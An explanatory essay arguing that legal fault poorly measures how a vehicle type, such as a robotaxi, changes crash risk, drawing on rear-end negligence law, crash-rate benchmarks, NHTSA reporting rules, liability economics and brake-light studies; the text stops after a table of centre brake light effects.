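# Why legal fault is a poor measure of how a type of vehicle changes crash risk

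## What legal fault decides and how crash risk is compared

Legal fault is the responsibility for a crash that traffic law, a court or an insurer assigns. Crash risk is how often crashes happen for a given amount of driving. A new kind of vehicle can have a high crash risk even if, as its maker may point out, other drivers were to blame for most of its collisions. The difference between fault and risk is clearest in rear-end crashes.

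In an ordinary rear-end crash, a car brakes on a city street, and the driver behind reacts too late and runs into it. Both the car in front (the struck vehicle) and the car behind (the striking vehicle) need repairs, and legal fault is used to decide who must pay for them. A court can decide that without considering what a road safety researcher wants to know, which is whether the crash would have happened with a different vehicle in front, such as one that braked more gently or had brighter brake lights.

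### How the law blames the driver behind

American lawsuits over crashes mostly depend on negligence, which Labarga (2012), writing for the Florida Supreme Court in *Birge v. Charron*, defined as the failure to use reasonable care under the circumstances. Normally the person who sues has to prove it. In a rear-end crash, the front driver often couldn't, because they were facing the other way and don't know why the car behind failed to stop. Labarga recounts a 1958 case in which a taxi hit the car of a couple who had been stopped in traffic for two or three minutes, and nobody explained why. The trial judge found for the taxi company because the couple had no evidence of negligence, but an appeals court reversed the decision by presuming that the taxi driver was negligent.

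Michigan has the same presumption in a statute. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code* (1949), a driver who overtakes and strikes the rear of another vehicle is "prima facie guilty of negligence", which means negligent unless evidence shows otherwise. According to FindLaw's *Michigan Compiled Laws, Chapter 257. Motor Vehicles § 257.402*, the owner of the struck vehicle cannot use this presumption if the crash happened between an hour after sunset and an hour before sunrise and the vehicle had no lit lamp that drivers behind could reasonably see.

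A driver who has hit another vehicle from behind can contest the presumption of negligence, often by blaming the other driver's stop. In Florida, the stop must have been unexpected as well as sudden. *The Front to Back of the Rear-End Rebuttable Presumption of Negligence*, a guide from the law firm Rumberger, treats an arbitrary stop on a highway as unexpected, but not hard braking for someone running a red light.

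*Birge v. Charron* arose from a crash in Sanford, Florida, in February 2007. A motorcycle flipped over as its driver tried to avoid the back of Warren Birge's car, and the motorcycle's passenger, Crystal Charron, sued Birge. On one version of events, Birge was doing 35 miles an hour on a clear road and slammed on his brakes for no reason. On another, he only slowed for a vehicle merging from a side road, and the motorcycle was following too closely. The trial judge ruled for Birge without resolving that dispute, relying on the presumption that the rear driver was at fault. The Florida Supreme Court held that a jury should decide the case. Once there is evidence that the front driver was negligent, Labarga wrote, the presumption loses its legal effect, and the jury weighs both drivers' conduct without it.

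Broken brake lights are another standard answer. New York Appellate Digest's *Question of Fact Raised in Rear-End Collision Case* (2013) describes a driver who ran into a stopped car and then sued the person he had hit. Most of the appeals judges thought his evidence about the other car's brake lights was good enough for a trial. Two dissented. Their opinion, published by New York Courts (2013), stressed that he had not noticed the car at all until a few seconds before the impact, in stop-and-go rush-hour traffic, and they held to their view even on the assumption that the lights had failed. (Merely not having seen any brake lights gets a driver nowhere, as another New York ruling, summarised in New York Appellate Digest's *In This Rear-End Collision Case, the Defendant’s Allegation He Did Not See*, makes plain.)

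The judges were arguing about whose carelessness should count, but there is much less to argue about when the question is risk. Broken brake lights make a car more likely to be hit from behind, whether or not the driver who hits it was also daydreaming.

### One crash, several verdicts

When both drivers were careless, the outcome depends on the state and the year. Under *contributory negligence*, the older rule, a person who was at all negligent cannot recover any compensation. Under *comparative negligence*, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame and reduces their compensation by that percentage. Florida's courts switched from contributory to comparative negligence in 1973, and the legislature wrote the change into statute in 1986.

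Suppose two drivers each have $10,000 of losses from a rear-end crash, and a jury would put 70% of the blame on the rear driver and 30% on the front driver for stopping without cause.

| Rule | Front driver recovers | Rear driver recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption stands, nobody examines the front driver's conduct | $10,000 | $0 |
| Comparative negligence, as in Florida in 2012 | $7,000 | $3,000 |
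| Contributory negligence, as in Florida before 1973 | $0 | $0 |

The braking, the speeds and the damage are identical in every row.

States that both divide blame by percentage can treat the same evidence differently. In Florida, after *Birge*, evidence of a needless stop sends the whole matter of fault to a jury. In New York, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Defendant’s Allegation Plaintiff’s Vehicle Stopped Suddenly for No Apparent Reason*, an appeals court held that such an allegation did not save the rear driver from losing on liability before trial, though any negligence by the front driver could still reduce the damages. The damages might be much the same in both states, but a database that records who was "at fault" might show different results. Florida's own appeals districts also differed until the state Supreme Court's ruling in November 2012. One required a rear driver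 who sued to show that they were not negligent at all, while another let the claim go ahead on evidence against the front driver.

Labarga called the rear-end presumption an "evidentiary tool", which fills a gap when nobody can say what happened. It is a sensible way to get bills paid, but it means that when a file lists the rear driver as at fault, the entry may reflect the presumption rather than a finding about what caused the crash. Even when a jury has weighed fault carefully, its finding leaves out any risk added by lawful behaviour, such as habitually braking harder than other drivers expect.

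### Crashes per mile

To find out whether a type of vehicle changes crash risk, researchers count how many times vehicles of that type are in a crash, whether they hit something or were hit, and divide by the miles they have driven. The result is the crash involvement rate, expressed per million miles. For rear-end crashes, researchers can split this rate into a striking rate and a struck rate, which are often more informative than the total.

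*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) is the main guide to such comparisons for automated vehicles, those whose software does all the driving within set conditions. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The checklist's authors came from universities, insurers and the industry, including the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise. Its fifteen recommendations cover matching the data, reporting the methods and not overstating the conclusions, and none of them involves assigning blame.

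One of them concerns an easy mistake with a large effect, which is comparing a rate that counts crashes with one that counts crashed vehicles. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, explains it on its safety data page with an example in which two cars each drive 100 miles and then crash into each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, so the *crash-level* rate is 0.5 per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed, so the *vehicle-level* rate is 1 per 100 miles. If an automated car also drives 100 miles and collides with a car outside its fleet, its company records one crash in 100 miles. Compared with the crash-level rate, this makes the automated car look twice as dangerous as the human drivers. The vehicle-level rate correctly shows no difference, since the automated car and the two human drivers each had one crash in 100 miles.

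This mistake is easy to make because official summaries tend to list crashes rather than crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) lists six earlier studies whose benchmarks from police reports were not vehicle-level rates. All five authors work at Waymo and have an interest in pointing out the mistake, since it makes human drivers look safer than they are, but their arithmetic is correct.

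The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. For example, one fleet might average 1 million miles between crashes where human drivers average 750,000, and another might average 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both fleets go 250,000 more miles between crashes than the human drivers do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

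### Compared with whom?

The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers that the comparison uses. With it in hand the sum is short:

percentage difference = (automated vehicles' crash rate ÷ human benchmark − 1) × 100

If a fleet has 2 crashes per million miles and the benchmark is 4, the fleet's crash rate is 50% lower. Nearly all of the difficulty is in choosing the benchmark.

Crash rates vary widely by place. Scanlon and colleagues found that human drivers had 2.4 injury crashes per million miles on freeways in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix, so comparison with a national average would make a fleet look too dangerous in Atlanta and too safe in Phoenix. Crash rates also depend on road type, because surface streets have intersections, cyclists and pedestrians, and freeways mostly do not. A good benchmark therefore uses the same kind of vehicle on the same kind of road in the same county,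 and preferably gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where the automated fleet drives most. Some mismatches remain even then. Crash rates are higher late at night, for example, but the public mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day with the data it uses.

The result also depends on which drivers the new vehicles are compared with. The usual benchmark is everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones. This benchmark is right for estimating how total crashes would change if the new vehicles replaced average driving. But sober, rested and attentive drivers crash at two-thirds of the general rate, according to one estimate cited by Scanlon and colleagues. A fleet could therefore crash less often than the average driver but more often than a sober, rested and attentive one.

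### Crashes that nobody reports

Human drivers do not report every crash, especially minor ones. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. For crashes with only property damage, its page gives the share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Companies running automated vehicles have sensors that record every contact, and the law requires them to report many of these. Comparing the two sets of records without adjusting for this difference makes the automated fleet look worse than it is.

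One way to correct for unreported crashes is to scale up the human figures. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the reported ones are 68% of the total, so 100 reported crashes imply about 147 actual ones. But the 32% is a national estimate, and drivers in San Francisco may report crashes more or less often than drivers elsewhere. If the correction is too large, the automated fleet will look safer than it is.

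The other remedy is to count only crashes that leave clear evidence on both sides of the comparison, such as those in which an airbag went off. Scanlon and colleagues point out that towing can mislead as a measure of severity, because an automated vehicle may need a tow after a fairly light impact that damaged a sensor, where a human would have driven the same car home. Where such doubts remain, they advise testing how far the answer depends on the assumptions, or making the choice that understates the automated vehicle's safety.

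### What a confidence interval means

Crashes are rare enough that chance can noticeably affect a fleet's measured crash rate. Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes in 5 million miles, a rate of 2 per million. If crashes occur independently at a steady average rate (the Poisson model, which is standard for such counts), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.7 per million. The 95% means that if the exercise were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. Waymo's page describes it as a 95% probability that the result is "not due to chance", which is a common mistake.

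With 100 crashes in 50 million miles, the rate is still 2 per million miles, but the interval shrinks to between 1.6 and 2.4. A human benchmark of 3 falls inside the small fleet's interval but outside the large fleet's, so only the large fleet's data show a difference from the benchmark. The benchmark is usually based on billions of miles of driving, so it adds almost no sampling uncertainty.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If a study's benchmark covers the wrong roads or omits a third of the human crashes, the interval can be narrow and the estimate still wrong.

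### Where the numbers come from

Police reports cover the most driving and supply most human benchmarks, but they have the gaps just described. Insurance claims are recorded in a more standard way, but a liability claim is generally counted against whoever has to pay, so the count again depends on fault. Instrumented cars, which are fitted with cameras and sensors for research, record minor collisions that no one would report. Researchers must then judge which collisions were police-reportable, meaning serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police.

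For automated vehicles, the main American source is the Standing General Order, which has required named companies to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 2021. The order covers a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts a vehicle as involved if it hits something, or if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's collision. A crash can therefore be reportable when a robotaxi brakes hard and two cars behind it hit each other, even if neither hits the robotaxi. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers exclude such cases. They include only crashes with contact to the Waymo vehicle, because police data do not list vehicles that made no contact. Applying the same rule to Waymo and human drivers is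 fair, but it leaves out this kind of contribution for both.

The order was not meant for comparing companies' safety. On its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that companies do not have to submit their mileage, so a company with more reported crashes may just have driven much further. Anyone calculating a crash rate has to get the mileage from another source, which in practice is the company itself.

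The reporting thresholds changed on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had to report any crash that caused property damage. They must still report every crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist, regardless of which party hit the other. They must report other crashes if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000. If they expect less damage than that, they must report the crash only if the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or object, or was the only vehicle involved.

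The rule treats rear-end crashes differently depending on which vehicle is struck. If a robotaxi hits the car in front and does $600 of damage, the crash goes into the federal data, but if the car behind hits the robotaxi and does the same damage, it does not. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the limits were meant to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle struck a stationary automated one. In the same notice, NHTSA acknowledges that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, but argues that the more severe cases will still be reported. Those reports may well be enough for spotting defects, which is the order's purpose. But the change complicates measuring how often other drivers hit these vehicles, because a rate that spans June 2025 mixes two definitions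 of a crash unless the analyst removes the minor crashes from both periods.

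## A hypothetical car that is never at fault but is hit twice as often

How often drivers run into the car ahead depends partly on how that car behaves, even if it is never legally at fault. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for almost 30 years, imagines a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly, or harder than a person would. The drivers behind it are used to following human drivers, so they keep hitting it, and they are at fault every time. The robotaxi has no at-fault crashes, but it crashes twice as often as human drivers do. Koopman asks whether the extra people injured don't count, and whether anyone would want to ride in such a car.

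He had made the argument more briefly in *The AV Blame Game* (2022). A company might be able to prove in court that all its crashes were someone else's fault, but its cars would still have a record of being twice as dangerous.

### The case for counting only at-fault crashes

People do judge robotaxis by fault. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* goes through 45 serious crashes and puts most of them down to human error. The clearest exception was a robotaxi in Austin whose front wheel came off. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, describes the industry as reasoning from "usually blameless" to "better than human drivers" to "safe enough". (In its own comparisons with human drivers, Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.)

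Koopman gives the arguments for sorting crashes by blame before answering them. It seems unfair for a company to lose public trust over crashes it didn't cause. While robotaxis are rare, nearly all their crashes involve a human road user, and sorting by blame shows how badly the humans drive. Robotaxis' sensors record enough to work out what happened, and insurers already sort claims by blame. Finally, if every car were a robotaxi and none was ever at fault, there might be far fewer crashes.

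Sensor recordings are weaker evidence of fault than they seem, because the company owns them and writes the crash report. Koopman describes two robotaxis that hit the same towed vehicle during the same tow. The company blamed the tow truck for positioning the vehicle "improperly", but later issued a recall to fix the problem. In another crash, a robotaxi turned left in front of an oncoming car that was speeding, and one person in each vehicle was hurt. The company said the other driver was mostly to blame, which may be true, but the turn was still a bad idea.

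The argument about a road full of robotaxis is better, and needs some arithmetic.

### What changes when one vehicle replaces another

To find the effect of a new vehicle on rear-end crashes, compare it with the vehicle that would otherwise have driven the same miles:

change in crashes per million miles = (striking rate + struck rate of the new vehicle) − (striking rate + struck rate of the old vehicle)

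The formula does not include fault. Suppose human-driven cars hit 0.43 vehicles from behind per million miles. If they hit only each other, every crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so they are also hit from behind 0.43 times per million miles. All the rates in this table are invented.

| Crashes per million miles | Striking | Struck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven car | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
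| Robotaxi | 0 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Change | −0.43 | +1.29 | +0.86 |

The robotaxi has 100% fewer at-fault crashes than the car it replaces, but it is in twice as many crashes overall. Drivers behind it are at fault in 1.72 crashes per million miles, up from 0.43.

A robotaxi that never hits anyone must be hit four times as often as a human-driven car to reach twice the human total. If other drivers hit it only twice as often, its total would equal the human total of 0.86.

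The formula assumes that other drivers keep crashing into each other as often as before, but that rate could rise or fall. A robotaxi's hard stop can make two cars behind it collide, and its struck rate doesn't include that crash. But robotaxis that keep to the speed limit may slow the traffic behind them and prevent crashes that wouldn't have involved them.

The formula also works better for the first robotaxis on a road than for the last. These robotaxis never strike anyone, so a road with nothing else on it would have no rear-end crashes. Supporters of at-fault metrics are right about that, but the road there could be unpleasant. If vehicles mix at random and human drivers never adjust, the number of rear-end crashes is proportional to

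(1 − p)(1 + 3p)

where p is the robotaxis' share of all miles. The first factor is the share of following vehicles that have a human driver. The second reflects the fact that these drivers are four times as likely to hit a robotaxi as another car. Crashes increase until robotaxis drive a third of all miles, when there are a third more crashes than at the start. They return to the original level at two-thirds, and only reach zero when the last human stops driving.

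Koopman expects humans and robotaxis to share the road for at least the next decade. He also doubts that cars that are never at fault would necessarily avoid crashing into each other, because some crashes are nobody's fault and machine learning may train cars to avoid blame without reducing harm.

### A driver 16 metres behind

Simple physics shows how the front car's braking can decide whether there is a crash. Two cars are travelling at the same speed v, and the front one brakes to a stop. The driver behind can use the gap between the cars plus the distance that the front car covers while braking. They need enough room for the distance they cover before reacting and their own braking distance. They avoid a crash if

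gap + v² / (2 × lead braking) ≥ v × reaction time + v² / (2 × follower braking)

*Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways* (2021) uses the same condition to model crashes in heavy traffic.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles an hour), and the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The following car covers 20.10 metres before braking and 14.96 metres while braking, or 35.06 metres in total. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in 22.45 metres, so the follower needs a gap of about 12.6 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 11.22 metres, and the follower needs a gap of about 23.8 metres.

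A driver 16 metres behind stops with more than 3 metres to spare in the first case. In the second, they hit the front car at 9.7 metres per second, or about 22 miles an hour. Their speed, gap and reaction time are the same in both cases, but they are at fault only in the second, because the first case has no crash.

Sixteen metres is a poor following distance because it gives the driver only 1.2 seconds. Someone who kept the usual two seconds would be 26.8 metres back and would stop in time either way. But robotaxis have to drive in front of both kinds of driver. With a driver 16 metres behind, a robotaxi can brake at up to 4.7 m/s² without being hit.

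The reaction time of 1.5 seconds is a simplification. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) traces it to a review from 2000, which gave 1.25 seconds for unexpected brake lights and 1.5 seconds for bigger surprises. Its analysis of recordings of real crashes and near-crashes showed that drivers respond to how fast the vehicle ahead is growing in their view. They typically began braking less than a second after this looming reached a certain level, and sooner in more urgent situations. So a driver probably reacts faster when the car ahead brakes harder. In the example, cutting the reaction time to one second doesn't prevent the crash at 8 m/s², but it reduces the impact speed from 9.7 to 3.7 metres per second.

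The trouble can also spread further back. *Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways* builds on a 1972 model by Brill, in which a line of cars stops one after another. If a driver's reaction time is longer than their following time (the gap in seconds), they must brake harder than the car in front did, which leaves less room for the next driver. A crash happens once the differences add up to more than a critical time:

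sum of (reaction time − following time) > v × (hardest possible braking − first car's braking) / (2 × first car's braking × hardest possible braking)

If the first car brakes at 4 m/s² and no driver behind it can brake harder than 6 m/s², the critical time is 0.56 seconds. Each driver following 16 metres behind the car ahead uses up 0.31 seconds of it. The first follower therefore stops safely, but the second follower hits the first follower. If the first car is a robotaxi, the crash involves only the two human drivers behind it.

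*Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways* also describes a test of an extended version of this model on video of 51 such stopping waves on a Minneapolis freeway. None of the 35 waves that ended without incident met the model's condition for a crash. In another 11, drivers swerved out of the lane, and all 11 waves would have met the condition if the drivers had stayed in it. Only three of the five crashes met it. Of the other two, one followed a sudden lane change and one involved a driver who showed no sign of reacting. The model is good at explaining crashes among drivers who are trying to stop, but is little help in explaining crashes among drivers who aren't looking.

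### Harms with two causes

Economists separated blame from cause long before robotaxis existed. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that harm is reciprocal, because preventing A from harming B harms A. He concluded that the problem is to decide which harm to allow.

*The Problem of Social Cost* discusses a man whose chimneys began to smoke whenever he lit a fire, after his neighbours rebuilt their house in 1876 with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof. A jury awarded him £40, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, and one of its judges held that the man had caused the nuisance himself by lighting the fires. Coase argued that both sides caused it, since removing either the wall or the fires would have stopped the smoke. Judges have to decide who is liable, he wrote, but "this should not confuse economists about the nature of the economic problem involved".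 Similarly, a rear-end crash in which the front car brakes at 8 m/s² needs both the hard braking and the short gap.

Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the legal rule would not affect the outcome. The man with the smoky chimneys would offer to pay his neighbours to move the timber, and they would count the money they turned down as a cost of keeping it there. But Coase thought that bargaining was often too expensive. It certainly is at a traffic light, where a robotaxi company cannot negotiate with each driver who pulls up behind one of its cars. If the law ignores how those cars brake, bargaining will not correct that.

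Vickrey (1968), in *Automobile Accidents, Tort Law, Externalities, and Insurance*, applied this kind of reasoning to cars and reached a conclusion he expected lawyers to find strange. Leaving aside the problem that crashes can ruin people, he argued that each driver in a two-car crash should pay its full cost, whoever was at fault, because either could have prevented the whole crash by driving differently or taking the train. Together the drivers would pay twice the cost of the crash, but what the victims receive need not equal what the drivers pay. Vickrey wanted drivers to have a reason to drive "defensively rather than merely nonnegligently", which a fault-based system does not give them.

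Vickrey's evidence came from four-lane freeways in California between 1960 and 1962. The quieter stretches had 1.18 crashes per million vehicle miles, and the busier ones had 1.45. From the difference, he calculated that the additional traffic brought 1.98 crashes per million additional miles. The extra driving therefore added more crashes per mile than the average rate suggested, though nobody was necessarily driving worse. He warned against relying too heavily on the exact figures, which measure the number of crashes, not their cost.

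The replacement formula needs to count each crash in full for every vehicle involved, because replacing a vehicle adds or removes whole crashes. Koopman prefers to divide each death equally among the vehicles in the crash, so that one death in a three-vehicle crash counts as 0.33 for each and the totals for all fleets add up. This works for describing an average, but it understates the effect of replacing a vehicle. Applied to the invented crash rates, it gives the human-driven car 0.43 crashes per million miles and the robotaxi 0.86. The robotaxi's rate is still double, but the difference is only 0.43, when the road actually has 0.86 more crashes per million miles. The other half of the increase is in the records of the drivers who hit the robotaxi.

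Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explained why even perfectly careful drivers can cause too many crashes. In his model, x is how carefully someone drives and y is how much they drive. The driver's benefit, after the cost of taking care, is a(x, y), and l(x) is the expected loss to other people per unit of driving. The best outcome for society maximises

a(x, y) − y × l(x)

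Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes as much care as the law requires pays no damages. The driver therefore maximises only a(x, y), ignoring the second term, and drives too much. Shavell's example is a city of careful taxi drivers. Their fares do not include the cost of injuries to pedestrians, so rides are too cheap, and the drivers carry too many passengers and cause too many accidents.

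Shavell noted that the same thing happens with anything else the legal standard of care leaves out, such as a company's research into safer technology. The standard only partly covers braking style. A needless stop can count as negligence, as in *Birge v. Charron*, but a habit of braking a bit too hard probably won't, so a carmaker has little legal reason to care about it.

Shavell dismissed the idea that reciprocity makes the concept of harm ambiguous, calling it "a misleading piece of folklore". In his model, both parties can affect the losses, and he analyzes what each would do under a given rule.

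Shavell returned to the subject in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). In his example, two people each lose $25,000 in a crash, so its cost to society is $50,000. If each compensates the other, each still ends up $25,000 worse off, the same as with no liability. Shavell proposed that they pay the damages to the state instead, so that each faces the full $50,000. His model assumes that all vehicles are autonomous, but the amounts are also useful for mixed traffic. With the invented crash rates and the usual presumption against the rear driver, rear-end crashes cost the owner of a human-driven car $21,500 per million miles (0.43 × $50,000) and the owner of the robotaxi nothing. Switching to the robotaxi therefore appears to save $21,500, even though total losses on the road rise by $43,000.

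### Tailgaters, perfect drivers and emergency stops

Tailgaters follow human drivers too, so the benchmark already includes the crashes they cause. The robotaxi looks worse only because of the 1.29 extra times per million miles that someone hits it, and tailgaters can't explain those unless robotaxis meet more of them. The objection that a careful car should not have to answer for tailgaters does have some force if the tailgater would otherwise have hit someone else, because then the robotaxi has not added a crash to the road. Vickrey called such a driver an "accident looking for a place to happen", and conceded that his own reasoning assumed no other crash would take the place of the one avoided.

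Safe driving also requires more than following the rules. *The AV Blame Game* considers an automated car that meets a vehicle coming the wrong way down its lane. The automated car has the right of way but should still pull over. Engineers call the party whose action starts a conflict the initiator, and the party that must react the responder. Koopman worries that a company whose main safety measure leaves out other people's mistakes has less reason to build a car that responds well to them. When a robotaxi causes a crash by braking needlessly, it is the initiator but still isn't blamed.

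A reader commenting on Koopman's essay argued that even a perfect driver would have about half the average number of deaths per mile, because other people would still crash into them. The American rate is 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so half is about 0.6. Koopman had assigned Waymo 0.47 deaths, using equal shares of two crashes, and thought this roughly comparable to a human figure of 0.63 to 0.7 over 100 million miles.

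The reader's argument is stronger. Koopman's 0.63 is the probability of at least one fatal crash when the average is one, so he should have compared 0.47 with 1 or more. Two crashes are far too few to settle the matter, and he admits that the data are thin. But the objection doesn't undermine the involvement rate. In the invented example, a car that never hits anyone and is hit at the average rate has 0.43 rear-end crashes per million miles, half the human total. The involvement rate reflects this difference. The at-fault rate is zero for both this car and the one with 1.72 crashes per million miles, so it can't distinguish them.

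Drivers may learn to leave robotaxis more room. In the example, the driver 16 metres behind would have to drop back about 8 metres to avoid a collision if the robotaxi braked at 8 m/s². Drivers do adjust to the vehicle ahead, but not always in the safer direction. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) cites road studies in which drivers followed vans and trucks more closely than cars. Researchers attribute this to the poorer view ahead.

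Evidence also suggests that drivers leave smaller gaps around automated cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used Waymo's recordings to compare 706 cases in which a human driver moved into the lane ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 in which one moved in ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for human drivers, and the difference was much the same at similar speeds. The paper also cites three earlier studies that found shorter headways behind automated cars.

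Their own result is less alarming than it sounds. In 91% of the cut-ins involving Waymo, the Waymo car was not closing on the car that had moved in front of it, and gaps under 5 metres were rarer than with human drivers. Cutting in front of a car is also different from following it. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car that they expect to give way, or may have correctly learned that it brakes smoothly. If they have learned to expect smooth braking, they would be closer to the car than before when it stopped suddenly. Struck rates measured on real roads, such as those for Waymo's driverless cars, already include the effect of any adjustment drivers have made.

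The hardest objection to answer is that a car sometimes has to brake hard. Suppose a child is standing 15 metres ahead when a robotaxi starts to brake from 30 miles an hour. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in time, but the driver 16 metres behind runs into it. If it brakes at 4 m/s², the driver behind can stop, but the robotaxi hits the child at about 17 miles an hour. Almost everyone would choose the rear-end crash. A measure that counted only rear-end crashes would penalise the robotaxi for that crash and give it no credit for avoiding the child, so a proper comparison has to include every type of crash and separate injuries from minor vehicle damage.

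That doesn't excuse braking harder than necessary. If the child is 20 metres away, the robotaxi can brake at 4.6 m/s², and both it and the car behind will stop with about half a metre to spare. A robotaxi that always braked at 8 m/s² would cause a needless crash. *Phantom braking*, in which a car brakes for something that isn't there, is even worse. Koopman calls it a very real issue for automated driving, and federal investigators have looked into robotaxis that brake unexpectedly.

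### Keeping both measures

Koopman would keep harm per mile, regardless of blame, as the main measure and add an at-fault rate beside it. Comparing the two would show whether robotaxis had made the roads safer or had only moved the blame onto human drivers. In the hypothetical example, the at-fault rate falls to zero while the total crash rate doubles, so the car has clearly moved the blame without making the roads safer.

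The at-fault rate would also reveal the opposite problem, a fleet that reduced total harm but still ran red lights. Koopman thinks a high rate of negligent driving is unacceptable even then. In a paper on acceptable safety, Koopman and Widen likewise want automated vehicles to meet several criteria at once, including lower overall risk, no negligent driving by the computer and no shifting of risk onto vulnerable people.

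For now, only the first of Koopman's two measures is ready to use. He wants objective methods for assigning blame, with transparent review and funding that doesn't bias the result, before he would trust an at-fault rate. Someone would also have to decide how to divide the blame when several people made mistakes, since state negligence rules differ, and how to treat crashes still in litigation, which can take years. An injured pedestrian with a small claim may not find a lawyer to argue against the company. Settlements typically admit no fault, so a company can keep a crash out of its at-fault figures by paying to settle.

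## Brake lights, emergency braking and red-light cameras

Ordinary traffic provides much more data than any robotaxi fleet on how the car in front affects rear-end crashes. A new brake light, automatic emergency braking and red-light cameras changed how cars signal or brake in front of other drivers, while the driver behind remained legally at fault in rear-end crashes.

### The third brake light

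Most cars have a red brake light in the middle of the rear, usually higher than the ones on each side. American regulators have required this centre light on new cars since the 1986 model year and on new light trucks (pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles) since 1994. It is meant to make the driver behind notice the braking sooner, and does not help the car's own driver stop. Kahane and Hertz (1998), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*, put the saving in reaction time at 0.11 seconds. At 30 miles an hour a car covers about 1.5 metres in that time, a small part of the extra room that a driver 16 metres behind needs when the car in front brakes hard.

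The early evidence came from taxis and company cars. In San Francisco, researchers fitted several hundred cabs with an amber light that showed following drivers how the cab was slowing. *Rear-End Collisions Reduced* (1974) reports that these cabs had 60.6% fewer rear-end collisions per mile than a control group. The difference was 5.4 collisions per million miles, which implies rates of about 3.5 for the cabs with the light and 8.9 for the control group.

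Trials of the red centre light followed. One that began in 1975 compared four lighting systems on 2,100 taxis in the Washington area, according to TR News (1989). Reilly, Kurke and Buckenmaier (1980) tracked 5,400 telephone company cars, half of them with the light, over a year and 55 million miles. *A field test of two single center, high mounted brake light systems* (Rausch, Wong and Kirkpatrick, 1981) reports a trial on New York taxis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund.

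In each trial, the light roughly halved "relevant" rear impacts, those in which the car had been braking before another vehicle hit it. About two-thirds of rear impacts are relevant, so Kahane and Hertz convert the results to a 34% to 36% reduction in all rear impacts.

If the researchers had counted only the crashes in which the test cars' drivers were at fault, they would probably have found no effect. A driver who brakes in traffic and is hit from behind is rarely to blame, with or without a centre light. The crashes the light prevented would have been blamed on the drivers behind, whose own cars had not changed.

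### Measuring the light without mileage

Once every new car had the light, there was no control group driving the same routes, and police files don't record how far each car has driven. Kahane and Hertz therefore used other crashes as a stand-in for mileage. The light should make little difference to how often a car hits a tree, or the car in front. If a group of cars has 13% more of those other crashes than an older group, it has presumably had about 13% more exposure to traffic, and without the light it should have had 13% more rear impacts too. The reduction due to the light is then

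1 − (rear impacts of new cars ÷ rear impacts of old cars) ÷ (other crashes of new cars ÷ other crashes of old cars)

Kahane and Hertz illustrate this with crashes in Florida in 1987.

| Model year | Rear impacts | Other crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, mostly without the light | 6,773 | 22,959 |
| 1986, with the light | 7,161 | 25,989 |

On the basis of the other crashes, the 1986 cars should have had 7,667 rear impacts. They had 7,161, which is 7% fewer.

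But the same calculation with 1980 cars instead of 1985 cars makes the light appear to increase rear impacts by 20%. Rear impacts make up a smaller share of crashes as cars age. In Florida, they were 23.4% of crashes for brand-new cars and 17.5% for 15-year-old cars. Kahane and Hertz suspect that older cars pass to younger, more aggressive drivers, who have more crashes of other kinds, or to places with less traffic. Whatever the reason, a comparison of new cars with old ones has to allow for this decline.

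They estimated this age trend separately in each of eight states and removed it. As a check, they applied the method to pairs of model years with the same brake lights, such as 1984 and 1985, where it should have found no difference. The average difference was about 0.2%, in the direction that would make the centre light look worse. They also allowed for the roughly one in ten owners of older cars who had added a centre light.

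| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in rear impacts | 5.1% | 8.5% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.5–7.7% | 6.1–10.9% | 4.8–9.5% | 2.9–5.8% |

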